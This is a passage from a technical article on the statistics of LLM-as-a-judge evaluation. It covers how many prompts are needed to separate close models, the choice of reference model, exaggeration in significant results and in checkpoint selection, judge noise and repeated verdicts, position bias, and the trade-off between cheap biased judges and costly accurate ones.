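If the reference model is much stronger or weaker than A and B, A and B will both lose or both win on most prompts. Suppose A beats a strong reference 12% of the time and B beats it 10% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A would beat B about 55% of the time. With 1,000 prompts and r = 0.5, the two-point gap is 2.0 standard errors. Against a reference as strong as B, the same difference in quality would produce a five-point gap, or 3.2 standard errors.

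Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues measured this loss on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026). They used each of 22 models in turn as the reference, or "anchor", and collected over 850,000 verdicts from five judges. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts did not help rank the others. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using o3 as the reference also produced the ranking that agreed least with one based on all possible pairs. Mid-ranked models worked best as references.

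They call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the reference. The judges graded wins and losses as slight or clear, so a slight win and a clear win counted as different verdicts. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference, and 61% with o3 Mini, the best reference. They then calculated how many prompts a sign test would need. This test counts how often one model does better than the other on the informative prompts and ignores the rest.

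| A's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as reference | Total with o3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

At 55%, even the best reference requires more than the 750 prompts available. These figures are for a one-sided test, which checks only whether A is better and so has a lower threshold. The two-sided test used above requires 783 informative prompts instead of 617, or about 1,740 prompts in total with o3 as the reference. A test that also used the size of each win would require fewer. For an average reference, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that a one-sided test of this kind requires 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the one-sided sign test.

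They advise skipping the external reference whenever a direct comparison will do. With three models, judging all three pairs takes the same number of verdicts as judging each model against a fourth. To test whether a new training method beats an existing one, the natural opponent is the model trained with the existing method. A direct comparison also doesn't rely on the judge being consistent across pairs. An LLM judge may prefer model A to the reference and the reference to model B, but still prefer B to A.

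### Unresolved pairs on public leaderboards

Large benchmarks run into the same problem when the models are close. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked two public leaderboards that score models on shared questions with right and wrong answers. For each pair of models, Kotawala took the observed gap and the correlation between their scores, then calculated N*, the number of questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power:

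N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired difference / gap²

The resolution ratio is the actual number of questions divided by N*. A pair is "resolved" if this ratio is at least 1 or, equivalently, if the gap is at least 2.80 standard errors.

The first dataset had five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, giving ten pairs per test. Of those 40 pairs, 11 were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to two points, and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. Every pair with a larger gap was resolved. The second dataset was the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved. The seventh-placed model trailed the sixth by 0.08 points, and detecting a gap that small would take about 2.7 million questions.

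The second result got worse when Kotawala accounted for related questions by grouping the MMLU-Pro questions into their 14 subjects, which left six of the nine pairs unresolved. For the fourth- and fifth-placed models, which were 6.6 points apart, the adjustment raised the number of questions needed from 433 to 13,621 because the gap came largely from particular subjects. With only 14 subjects, the adjustment is imprecise. Repeated resampling of the subjects nearly always left five or six pairs unresolved.

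A pair of models can count as unresolved even if one is better and the gap between them is statistically significant. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, Gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. Two versions of McNemar's test gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054, either side of the usual 0.05 cutoff, yet the benchmark had only half the questions needed for 80% power. The ratio is also a demanding standard, because when the true gap is exactly large enough for 80% power, the observed gap will be smaller half the time and the pair will count as unresolved. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the ratio contains the same information as the p-value. Its advantage is that it shows how much larger the benchmark would need to be. A ratio of 0.5, for example, means that it would need twice as many questions.

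By the same standard, a head-to-head win rate on 128 examples needs to be about 62%, while 59.4% is enough for significance.

Kotawala also describes an easy mistake with sample-size calculators. If the true scores are 65% and 60% and r = 0.3, a paired test needs 1,028 questions for 80% power. According to Kotawala, a standard textbook formula and two popular tools, G*Power and R's pwr package, give 736 questions per model for an unpaired test. A researcher who multiplies by 1 − r to allow for pairing gets 515, half the number required, because 736 accounts for the variance of only one model's score. With 515 questions, the power is about 51%.

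The arithmetic is right, but the list of affected tools deserves some caution. The usual formula for comparing two independent groups, which Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* sets out, gives about 1,471 questions per model. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives the correct answer to within a few questions. A test of one model against a fixed score would need 736. Anyone planning to use this shortcut can enter 65% and 60% into their calculator and check whether it gives 1,471 or 736. Kotawala makes no claim about how often published studies contain the mistake.

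### Significant results from small samples exaggerate

Low power also means that the differences a test detects tend to be exaggerated. Suppose A's true win rate is 53% and the judge compares the models on 128 examples. A will win about 68 on average but needs 76 (59.4%) for a significant lead. About 9% of samples give a significant result in either direction. When A comes out significantly ahead, its observed win rate averages about 61%, which is 11 points above 50% and nearly four times the true lead of 3 points.

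Roughly 4% of the significant results wrongly favor B, which is about 0.3% of all samples. These problems are much smaller with 1,000 examples. A true win rate of 53% then reaches significance about half the time, the average significant win rate is 54.3%, and B is almost never significantly ahead.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warned language researchers about both errors, which statisticians call Type M (for magnitude) and Type S (for sign). Most of the human evaluations they examined had too few items or raters. They also pointed out that the errors distort a whole literature if researchers publish only significant findings, because readers never see the nonsignificant results that would have balanced the exaggerated ones.

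A confidence interval is less reliable once results have been filtered for significance. For 76 wins in 128, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 50.7% to 67.5%, which includes the true win rate of 53%. But among samples where A is significantly ahead, the interval contains 53% only about two-thirds of the time. A published win rate of 60% on 128 examples is therefore better evidence about which model is ahead than about how far ahead it is, particularly when the change being tested was small.

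### Picking the best of ten checkpoints

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate similarly exaggerates how good it is, even without a significance test. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their win rates have independent errors. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so with 128 examples the winning checkpoint will look about 6.8 points better than it is, and with 1,000 examples about 2.4 points better. For the best of 50 checkpoints, the figures are 9.9 and 3.6 points.

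Checkpoints judged on the same prompts against the same reference have correlated errors, because prompts that happen to suit one checkpoint probably suit the others too. Only the error they don't share affects which of the ten wins, so the exaggeration shrinks by the same factor as before, √(1 − r).

| Correlation between checkpoints | Best of ten, 128 examples | Best of ten, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
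| 0 | 6.8 points too high | 2.4 points too high |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The shared luck still adds uncertainty to the reported win rate, but it doesn't favour the winner, because it can push all ten win rates up or down together.

If the ten checkpoints are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen, and only the reported win rate is distorted. The choice matters when one is better. Suppose one has a true win rate of 55% and the other nine have 50%. With independent errors, the better checkpoint scores highest about 38% of the time with 128 examples and 92% of the time with 1,000. At r = 0.5, the figure for 128 examples rises to about 54%.

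Judging the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts easily removes the exaggeration, because those prompts played no part in the selection. This requires one more set of verdicts on top of the ten or 50 already collected. Putting an ordinary confidence interval around the win rate that decided the selection does not remove the exaggeration.

### When fewer than 100 examples are enough

*How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) found that clear preferences between summarisation models emerged from fewer than 100 examples, and that 50 were enough to establish which of two models people prefer.

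Their study compared GPT-4 with two older open models, FlanT5-XXL and StableLM. They took 100 articles from each of three news collections (CNN/Daily Mail, XSUM and Newsroom) and hired professional proofreaders to rank the three models' summaries of each article. Each collection had three proofreaders except XSUM, which had one. To test whether fewer articles would have been enough, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of 25 articles and 1,000 of 50 from each set of 100. They report that the preferred model never changed with subsets of 50. With subsets of 25, it changed for a few of the pairs in the most extreme subsets.

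Three models and three collections give nine comparisons. For each one, the table shows the preferred model's win rate on all 100 articles and the number of examples the formula above would require if that were the true rate.

| Win rate on 100 articles | Number of comparisons | Examples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 79% | 5 | 21 |
| 68% | 1 | 58 |
| 58% | 1 | 304 |
| 54% | 1 | 1,224 |

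In seven of the nine comparisons, the gap was so large that fewer than 60 examples would do. The power calculation matches what Shaib and colleagues found for these pairs, but the figure of 50 is too low for models that are much closer together. GPT-4 and StableLM, for example, differ greatly in ability. Two neighbouring checkpoints, or two training methods applied to the same base model, are more likely to resemble the pairs in the last two rows.

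For those rows, the subsets are weaker evidence than they seem. Each subset of 50 contains half of the same 100 articles, so it will tend to agree with the full set even if the full set is misleading. A new sample of 50 articles would vary more. If the true win rate were 58%, the weaker model would win more than half of a new sample of 50 about 10% of the time, and if it were 54%, about 24% of the time. Even the results on all 100 articles don't establish which model people prefer. Treating each article as one verdict, the Wilson interval is 48% to 67% for the 58% result and 44% to 63% for the 54% result, and both include 50%.

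The published figures for the closest pair, StableLM and FlanT5 on CNN/Daily Mail, are also inconsistent. StableLM won 54% on all 100 articles, but the paper reports an average of 72% over the subsets of 50. Random subsets should average close to 54%, and FlanT5 should have come out ahead in about one in six of them. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so this pair isn't evidence that 50 examples are enough for a close comparison.

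Studies also differ in what they count as telling two models apart. Shaib and colleagues asked whether a subset gave the same winner as the full set, which is an easier test than reaching statistical significance and much easier than measuring the size of the lead. They note that win rates varied considerably between subsets, and they leave to future work how many examples are needed to measure strength reliably.

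Another result from Shaib and colleagues shows that 100 examples can establish a large difference but may not establish a small one. They asked the same people to rank the summaries again with particular uses in mind. When readers judged which summary best captured the main details, StableLM's win rate against GPT-4 on CNN/Daily Mail rose from 21% to 76%, far more than chance could explain. When they imagined monitoring the news for important world events, StableLM's win rate against FlanT5 fell from 54% to 47%. Shaib and colleagues describe both as reversals of preference, but a seven-point change on 100 articles could easily be chance.

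## Should the budget buy repeated verdicts or new prompts?

An LLM judge sometimes gives a different verdict when it sees the same two responses again. A researcher who has judged 128 examples and can afford 128 more verdicts could therefore judge the same responses again or judge responses to 128 new prompts. New prompts always give a more precise win rate for the same number of verdicts. Repeats can be worth buying only if a new prompt costs more than a verdict, and if the judge rarely changes its verdict, the prompt must cost far more.

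### Variance between prompts and within them

Suppose that on prompt i the judge would prefer the model's response with probability qᵢ if it saw the same pair of responses many times. The variance of a single verdict then has two parts:

B = variance of qᵢ across prompts

W = average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

B comes from differences between prompts, and W is judge noise. Without ties they add up to p(1 − p), the variance from the earlier formula. If the researcher collects K verdicts on each of n prompts and averages them,

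standard error = √((B + W/K)/n)

Miller derives the same split for models that answer each question several times. Repeated verdicts shrink only the W term, while new prompts shrink both terms. With a fixed total of N = nK verdicts, the squared error is (BK + W)/N. This rises with K, so one verdict per prompt is best when new prompts are free.

Running the judge twice on the same responses is enough to estimate W. Two verdicts on prompt i disagree with probability 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), so W is half the overall disagreement rate. With ties, W is half the average squared difference between the two scores, so a change from a win to a tie counts a quarter as much as a change from a win to a loss.

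The table compares a stable judge, whose two runs disagree on 5% of examples, with an unstable one, whose runs disagree on 30%. Both win rates are near 50%.

| | 5% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Error, 128 prompts, one verdict each (points) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Error, 128 prompts, two verdicts each | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Error, 128 prompts, five verdicts each | 4.2 | 3.2 |
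| Error, 128 prompts, unlimited verdicts | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Error, 256 prompts, one verdict each | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Unlimited repeats are worth about 14 extra prompts with the stable judge and 192 with the unsteady one. Even with the unsteady judge, repeating all 128 verdicts once helps less than adding 128 new prompts.

Judge noise makes up a larger share of the variance when two models are compared against the same reference. Pairing their verdicts cancels some of the variation between prompts but not the judge's random changes, which are unrelated for the two models. If the models' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the stable judge's noise makes up a fifth of the variance of the difference, compared with a tenth for a single win rate. Unlimited repeats would then lower the error of the difference from 4.4 points to 4.0.

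### Randomness in the responses

So far each response has stayed fixed, but the model under test produces its responses partly at random and might write a better or worse one next time. Wang calls this prediction noise, as opposed to data noise, which comes from having a finite set of questions. Sampling new responses can average out prediction noise, but repeating verdicts on the same response can't, so this noise counts towards B in the split above.

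Let P be the variance between prompts, G the variance between responses to the same prompt and J the judge noise. With R responses to each prompt and K verdicts on each response,

standard error = √((P + G/R + J/(RK))/n)

Generating a new response and judging it once reduces both G and J, whereas a repeated verdict reduces only J.

Response noise can be large. In one of Miller's examples, answers are right or wrong and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two-thirds of the variance then lies within questions, so averaging two answers per question removes a third of the total variance, and averaging four removes half. In a related example with 198 questions, he calculates that going from one answer per question to ten, for each of two models, lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the paired variance corrected as before,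 the figures are 12.9 and 6.8. Spreading the same number of answers over 1,980 questions would lower the corrected figure to 4.1.

### The best number of repeats

New prompts aren't always free. Let g be the cost of a new prompt with its responses, and j the cost of a verdict. Each prompt then costs g + jK, so the budget buys budget/(g + jK) prompts. Putting this into the standard error formula gives

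squared error = (Bg + Wj + BjK + Wg/K) / budget

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

K = √((W/B) × (g/j))

K must be a whole number, so we can compare K = 1 with K = 2 directly. A second verdict on the same prompt is worth buying only if g/j exceeds 2B/W. That means a new prompt must cost more than 18 verdicts with the stable judge, or more than 1.3 with the unsteady one.

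If a verdict costs $0.012, as before, the prompts come from a free public collection, and a response costs $0.01 to generate, the formula gives 0.3 for the stable judge and 1.1 for the unsteady one, so both should judge each prompt once.

If an expert charges $5 to write each reference response, the formula gives 7 verdicts per prompt for the stable judge and 25 for the unsteady one. About $642 would pay for 128 prompts with one verdict each, for an error of 4.4 points. The same budget would cover 126 prompts with 7 verdicts each from the stable judge, for an error of 4.3 points, or 121 prompts with 25 verdicts each from the unsteady judge, for an error of 3.0. So with a stable judge, repeats make little difference even when new prompts are very expensive.

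Repeats can also cost less than first verdicts. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, requested eight judgements in a single call, and the provider charges for a call's input tokens only once. In the running example, this halves the price of an extra verdict to $0.006. Because the input is now charged once per prompt, its cost moves from j to g, and the ratio g/j rises from 0.8 to 2.7. The stable judge should still give one verdict per prompt, but the unsteady judge should now give two, which lowers the error by about 6% for the same money.

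A researcher can find out which case applies by judging a pilot set of 50 prompts twice. If no verdicts change, the Wilson interval for the disagreement rate runs from 0% to 7%, which is low enough that ordinary prompts don't need repeated verdicts.

Once a researcher has judged every prompt in a fixed benchmark, judge noise is the only error left, and repeated verdicts are the only way to reduce it.

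Research on human labels partly supports spreading the budget over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated fixed budgets on collections of emotion labels and found that spreading labels over more items did better in all 15 settings, significantly so in 14, but it warns against treating this as a universal rule. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of ratings per item for a reliable test ranged from 9 to 100, depending on the dataset and how the analysis modelled raters. People often disagree about toxicity and safety, so W is large. Some of the tests also used measures such as mean absolute error, which probably require an accurate rating for each item, not just an accurate average.

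### How often verdicts change at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so a judge should in principle return the same verdict every time. Ayyagari tested this in ten repeat runs. All four judges ran at temperature zero on one cloud platform and received the same stored responses from ten candidate models each time.

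Ten runs make 45 pairs. The flip rate of one comparison is the share of those pairs in which the two verdicts differ, including when only one of them is a tie. The judge's flip rate is the average over all prompts and candidates. This is the same disagreement rate as in the split above, so half of it equals W, or slightly more than W when there are ties. The last column applies each judge's higher flip rate to 128 prompts at a win rate near 50%.

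| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Error with unlimited repeats (points; 4.4 with one verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 4.0 |

The changes came from a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This disagreement rate was similar for all four judges (34% to 40%), so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons had verdicts that varied.

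Ayyagari didn't establish why the verdicts changed. Earlier work suggests that rounding errors depend on which other requests the provider processes at the same time, and that requests may run on different hardware. The measured rates may be too low, because a judge would look more consistent than it is if the provider stored and reused earlier answers. If the provider did this more often for Haiku, that could explain some of Haiku's stability.

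Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, and Ayyagari couldn't tell whether more reasoning would make it more or less stable. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports one result from another model, Gemma 4 31B, whose calls varied more when it was allowed to write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

Flip rates also depend on how close the responses are. In a pilot study, Ayyagari had Haiku compare two related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, on 80 prompts. The flip rate was 2.9%, more than 20 times Haiku's rate on Arena-Hard in the main study. The pilot also collected verdicts as free text instead of in a fixed format, so closeness may not be the only reason for the higher rate. Still, a flip rate measured on models of very different quality may not apply to neighbouring checkpoints.

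### Judge noise in rankings

Ayyagari resampled the data in three ways to find out how much of the uncertainty in a ranking comes from the judge. The first drew new sets of prompts and averaged each prompt's ten verdicts to imitate a judge with no noise. The second kept the prompts fixed and drew one of the ten verdicts at random for each. The third drew new sets of prompts and one random verdict for each prompt. For each method, Ayyagari counted how many of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ten-model ranking could not be ordered with 95% confidence.

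Prompt sampling alone left between two and seven pairs of neighbouring ranks unresolved, depending on the judge and benchmark, and judge noise alone left between zero and four. Combining them left the same number as prompt sampling alone in six of the seven cases and one more in the seventh, so a noiseless judge would have left nearly as many pairs unresolved. The count is a coarse measure because added noise changes it only when a pair crosses the 95% line, but it agrees with the variance split, in which a 5% flip rate accounts for a tenth of the variance of a single win rate.

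Judge noise matters more when the same benchmark is run repeatedly. Gemini gave Llama 4 Maverick a win rate of 39.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and Llama 3.3 70B 39.3%. With a 5.29% flip rate and 805 prompts, the difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points from judge noise alone, so the order should reverse in about 36% of runs. It reversed in four of the ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, more than half of all pairs of runs had different sets of top three models on Arena-Hard.

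Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for any published leaderboard entry, and an interval that accounts for prompt sampling. Five runs show how stable a judge is, but they are an inefficient way to make a win rate more precise. For the stable judge, five runs on 128 prompts give an error of 4.2 points, while the same 640 verdicts on 640 different prompts would give 2.0.

### Fifty verdicts on the same question

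In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected many more repeats on a much smaller set. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared two responses to 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. The responses were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately.

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but Yagubyan defines flip rate differently from Ayyagari, as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. If nine verdicts out of ten agree, Yagubyan's definition gives 10% and Ayyagari's gives 20%. An average of 13.6% corresponds to between 14% and 24% on Ayyagari's definition. Flip rates also varied widely between questions. For each judge, eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20%, while GPT-4o mini never changed its verdict on another eight.

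Some of this isn't judge noise. Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses on every trial, so a judge that consistently favours the first response would seem to change its verdict at random. At temperature zero, with ten trials per question, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. If the order still varied in those trials, it may account for some of the remaining flips.

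Yagubyan calculates that a 100-question benchmark would contain 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run. The win rate would move by much less than 13.6 points, because some errors favour one model and some favour the other. Judge noise at this level gives a standard error of roughly 3 points on 100 questions, compared with a total standard error of 5 points for a win rate near 50%.

Repeating a verdict doesn't show how the judging prompt's wording affects it either. On ten of the questions, Yagubyan gave each of two judges a second set of instructions with the same meaning, and the preferred response changed in five of the 20 cases. Collecting more verdicts under either wording would only measure that wording's result more precisely.

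### Majority votes and averages

Yagubyan recommends taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts. A single verdict matched the majority verdict of all 50 in 86.6% of cases, and a vote of 11 matched it in 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90% agreement.

A majority vote makes sense when each prompt needs its own decision, such as which response to keep. It's less suitable for estimating a win rate. The vote turns every prompt into a win or a loss, so the variance near a 50% win rate returns to 0.25 and the error on 128 prompts stays at 4.4 points, however many verdicts go into each vote. Averaging the same verdicts lowers the unsteady judge's error towards 2.8 points.

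Voting also changes what the win rate measures. If a judge prefers model A's response 60% of the time on every prompt, averaging the repeated verdicts gives a win rate of 60%, but a majority vote over enough repeats gives 100%. Voting therefore makes A's lead easier to detect but greatly overstates how strongly the judge prefers A.

Lowering the temperature can have the same effect. Miller makes this point about the model under test, but the arithmetic also applies to judges. Suppose that at temperature 1 the probability of a win is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, so B is 1/12. If temperature zero makes every prompt with a probability above one-half a certain win and every other prompt a certain loss, W disappears but B rises to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, and repeats can no longer reduce any of it.

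Repeats can improve individual judgements when the judge gives scores. Lail and Markham had judges score four responses to each prompt from 1 to 10, and counted a judgement as correct only if the right response scored strictly highest. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 71.7% with one score to 81.5% with the average of eight, at five times the cost. Most of the gain came from the first three scores. Every tie counted as an error, and the share of ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, so much of the improvement probably came from breaking ties.

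Repeated verdicts can agree and still be wrong. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* points out that the accuracy of a vote also depends on whether the verdicts lean towards the correct answer. If they lean towards the wrong one, more repeats make the vote more likely to be wrong.

### Judging in both orders

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first on 20% of prompts and the better response on the rest, where each of two models is better half the time. A model's win rate is then 60% if its response always comes first and 40% if it always comes second. Adding more prompts in the same order would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

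Judging each pair in both orders and averaging gives the correct 50%, but it takes two calls per prompt, which doubles the cost of judging. Choosing the order at random for each prompt also gives 50% on average with only one call, but the order effect then becomes part of W.

| Design | Verdicts | Average win rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 prompts, model's response always second | 128 | 40% | 4.3 |
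| 128 prompts, random order | 128 | 50% | 4.4 |
| 128 prompts, both orders | 256 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 256 prompts, random order | 256 | 50% | 3.1 |

If new prompts are cheap, the money is better spent on judging twice as many prompts once each, with the two answers in random order. Judging each prompt in both orders is worth the cost when the researcher has run out of prompts, needs a fair verdict on each one, or wants to measure position bias. A subset of the prompts may be enough to measure the bias.

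Ayyagari always showed the reference response first in the main study, so any position bias would have shifted the win rates, and repeated runs couldn't have revealed it. The pilot study swapped the order, and the same model won all ten runs either way. But one of the two models was clearly better, so a bias of several points could have gone unnoticed. Ayyagari suggests testing the swap on closely matched models.

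Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o mini favoured response A on 21 of 29 questions and interprets this as a preference for the response shown first. The evidence is ambiguous because the paper uses "A" both for the response shown first and for the response GPT-4o mini wrote. If "A" here means the response GPT-4o mini wrote, the result would suggest that the judge favoured its own responses. Yagubyan acknowledges that such a preference could explain part of the result.

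### Giving more repeats to uncertain items

If verdicts change on only some items, a researcher could repeat just those. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a method for judges that give each response a numerical score. The method aims to make every response's average score accurate by minimising the largest error on any single item.

They start with the case where the variance of each item's scores is already known. Their algorithm, ROBIN, sends each new query to the item with the largest value of

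variance of its scores / number of scores so far

This ratio is the squared standard error of the item's average. Always querying the item with the largest ratio evens out the ratios, so each item's share of the queries becomes proportional to its variance.

In practice nobody knows the variances beforehand. A second algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, estimates them as it goes:

1. It queries every item the same number of times as a warm-up.
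2. It estimates each item's variance, and raises the estimate to allow for the small number of scores so far.
3. It sends the next query to the item with the largest raised variance per score.
4. It updates that item's average and variance, and repeats the previous step until the budget runs out.

Raising the estimates protects against neglecting an item whose first few scores happened to agree.

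Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompt–response pairs. They collected 30 scores per pair from each of two small judges, on each of four qualities such as helpfulness, and simulated queries by drawing from those scores. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the largest error was 0.41 points after 50,000 evenly spread queries. ROBIN-HOOD reduced this to 0.27 with the same number of queries, slightly better than the 0.29 from 100,000 evenly spread queries. They conclude that the method roughly halves the number of queries needed, but in four of their eight comparisons, ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 queries was somewhat less accurate than even spreading with 100,000.

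The method has the wrong objective for estimating a win rate. Suppose three items have score variances of 4, 1 and 1, and we have 60 queries to divide among them.

| Allocation | Queries per item | Largest squared error on one item | Squared error of the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 20, 20, 20 | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| Proportional to variance (ROBIN) | 40, 10, 10 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| Proportional to standard deviation | 30, 15, 15 | 0.13 | 0.030 |

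ROBIN halves the largest squared error, but for any set of variances it leaves the overall average exactly as uncertain as spreading verdicts evenly does. The best allocation for the average is proportional to the standard deviation, but its advantage here is small. None of the three allocations reduces the variance between prompts, which accounts for most of the error when the judge is stable.

The warm-up alone would also take too many verdicts for a small sample. Saha and colleagues used about 20 queries per item, and when they halved this, the method lost most of its advantage. At 20 queries each, 128 examples would need 2,560 verdicts before the algorithm makes its first choice.

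## When are 1,000 cheap verdicts worth more than 128 costly ones?

A larger sample can't make a judge more accurate, so whether 1,000 cheap verdicts are worth more than 128 costly ones depends on how often the cheap judge is wrong, and even more on whether its mistakes tend to favour one model.

### When the mistakes are balanced

Suppose people prefer model A's response on a share t of prompts, and the judge picks the response that people prefer with probability a, whichever model wrote it. The judge gives A a win either by being right on a prompt where people prefer A or by being wrong on one where they don't:

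observed win rate = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(t − 0.5)

The judge's mistakes shrink A's measured lead. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the measured lead is 60% of its true size, so a true win rate of 60% is measured as 56%. If the judge is right 65% of the time, the same win rate is measured as 53%.

The standard error near 50% is about the same as before, so the researcher is looking for a smaller lead in equally noisy data. Since the number of verdicts needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, n verdicts from this judge have about the same power as

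effective sample size = n × (2a − 1)²

error-free verdicts.

| Judge's accuracy | Effective size of 128 verdicts | Effective size of 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 40 |
| 65% | 12 | 90 |
| 70% | 20 | 160 |
| 80% | 46 | 360 |
| 90% | 82 | 640 |
| 100% | 128 | 1,000 |

If the costly judge is 80% accurate and the cheap one 65%, the 1,000 cheap verdicts are worth about 90 error-free verdicts, and the 128 costly ones about 46. When A's true win rate is 60%, the cheap sample detects A's lead 49% of the time and the costly sample 25%. To match the 128 costly verdicts with 1,000 of its own, the cheap judge needs an accuracy of only 61% if the costly judge is 80% accurate, and 68% if the costly judge never errs.

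Power measures only how likely a test is to detect which model is ahead. An observed win rate of 53% is still a poor estimate of a true 60%, and collecting more verdicts would not bring it closer to 60%.

### When the mistakes favour one model

Balanced mistakes shrink a lead but can't reverse it. Unbalanced ones can. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula, which uses two accuracies instead of one. Let a_A be the judge's accuracy on prompts where people prefer A, and a_B its accuracy where they prefer B:

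observed win rate = t × a_A + (1 − t) × (1 − a_B)

With a_A at 70% and a_B at 60%, the average accuracy is still 65%, but two equally good models get win rates of 55% and 45%. For equally good models, the bias is half the gap between the two accuracies.

We can now work out how much bias a cheap judge can have before its larger sample stops being worth it. Take the costly judge's preference as the target, so that its 128 verdicts contain sampling error but no bias, and assume a win rate near 50%. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the target, which equals the squared bias plus the variance:

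128 costly verdicts: 0.25/128 = 0.00195

1,000 cheap verdicts: bias² + 0.25/1,000 = bias² + 0.00025

The cheap sample is more accurate while bias² is below 0.00170, which means a bias below about 4.1 percentage points.

Adding more cheap verdicts barely raises this limit. Even an unlimited supply would raise it only to 4.4 points, because the variance disappears but the squared bias stays. If the bias were five points, 128 costly verdicts would still be better than a million cheap ones.

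The confidence interval does not reflect this, because it is calculated from the variance alone. The table assumes a target win rate of 50%. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 4.4 points for the 128 costly verdicts.

| Cheap judge's bias (points) | Typical error with 1,000 verdicts (points) | 95% intervals that contain the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 90% |
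| 2 | 2.5 | 76% |
| 4.1 | 4.4 | 25% |
| 6 | 6.2 | 3% |
| 10 | 10.1 | under 0.1% |

At the break-even point, three-quarters of the cheap samples would show a statistically significant lead for a model that is no better than its rival. A larger sample makes this error more likely. With a bias of five points, a 95% interval contains the target 79% of the time with 128 verdicts, but only 11% of the time with 1,000.

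Fiedler found a severe case when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, made it look 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. These were judgements of correctness rather than preference, but win rates can go wrong in the same way.

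The agreement rate between two judges puts a ceiling on the bias without revealing its size. If they disagree on 20% of prompts, the bias could be anything from zero, when the disagreements split evenly, to 20 points, when they all favour the same model. Running both judges on the same 128 prompts measures the bias with a standard error of about √(0.2/128), or 4.0 points. That is enough to expose a bias of 15 points but not to distinguish two points from six. (Costly labels can also help to correct the bias, as well as measure it.)

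If the target is human preference, the costly judge's bias counts too. The cheap sample is more accurate when its squared bias is below the costly judge's squared bias plus 4.1². For example, if the costly judge is off by five points, the cheap one can be off by up to 6.5.

### How often judges agree with people

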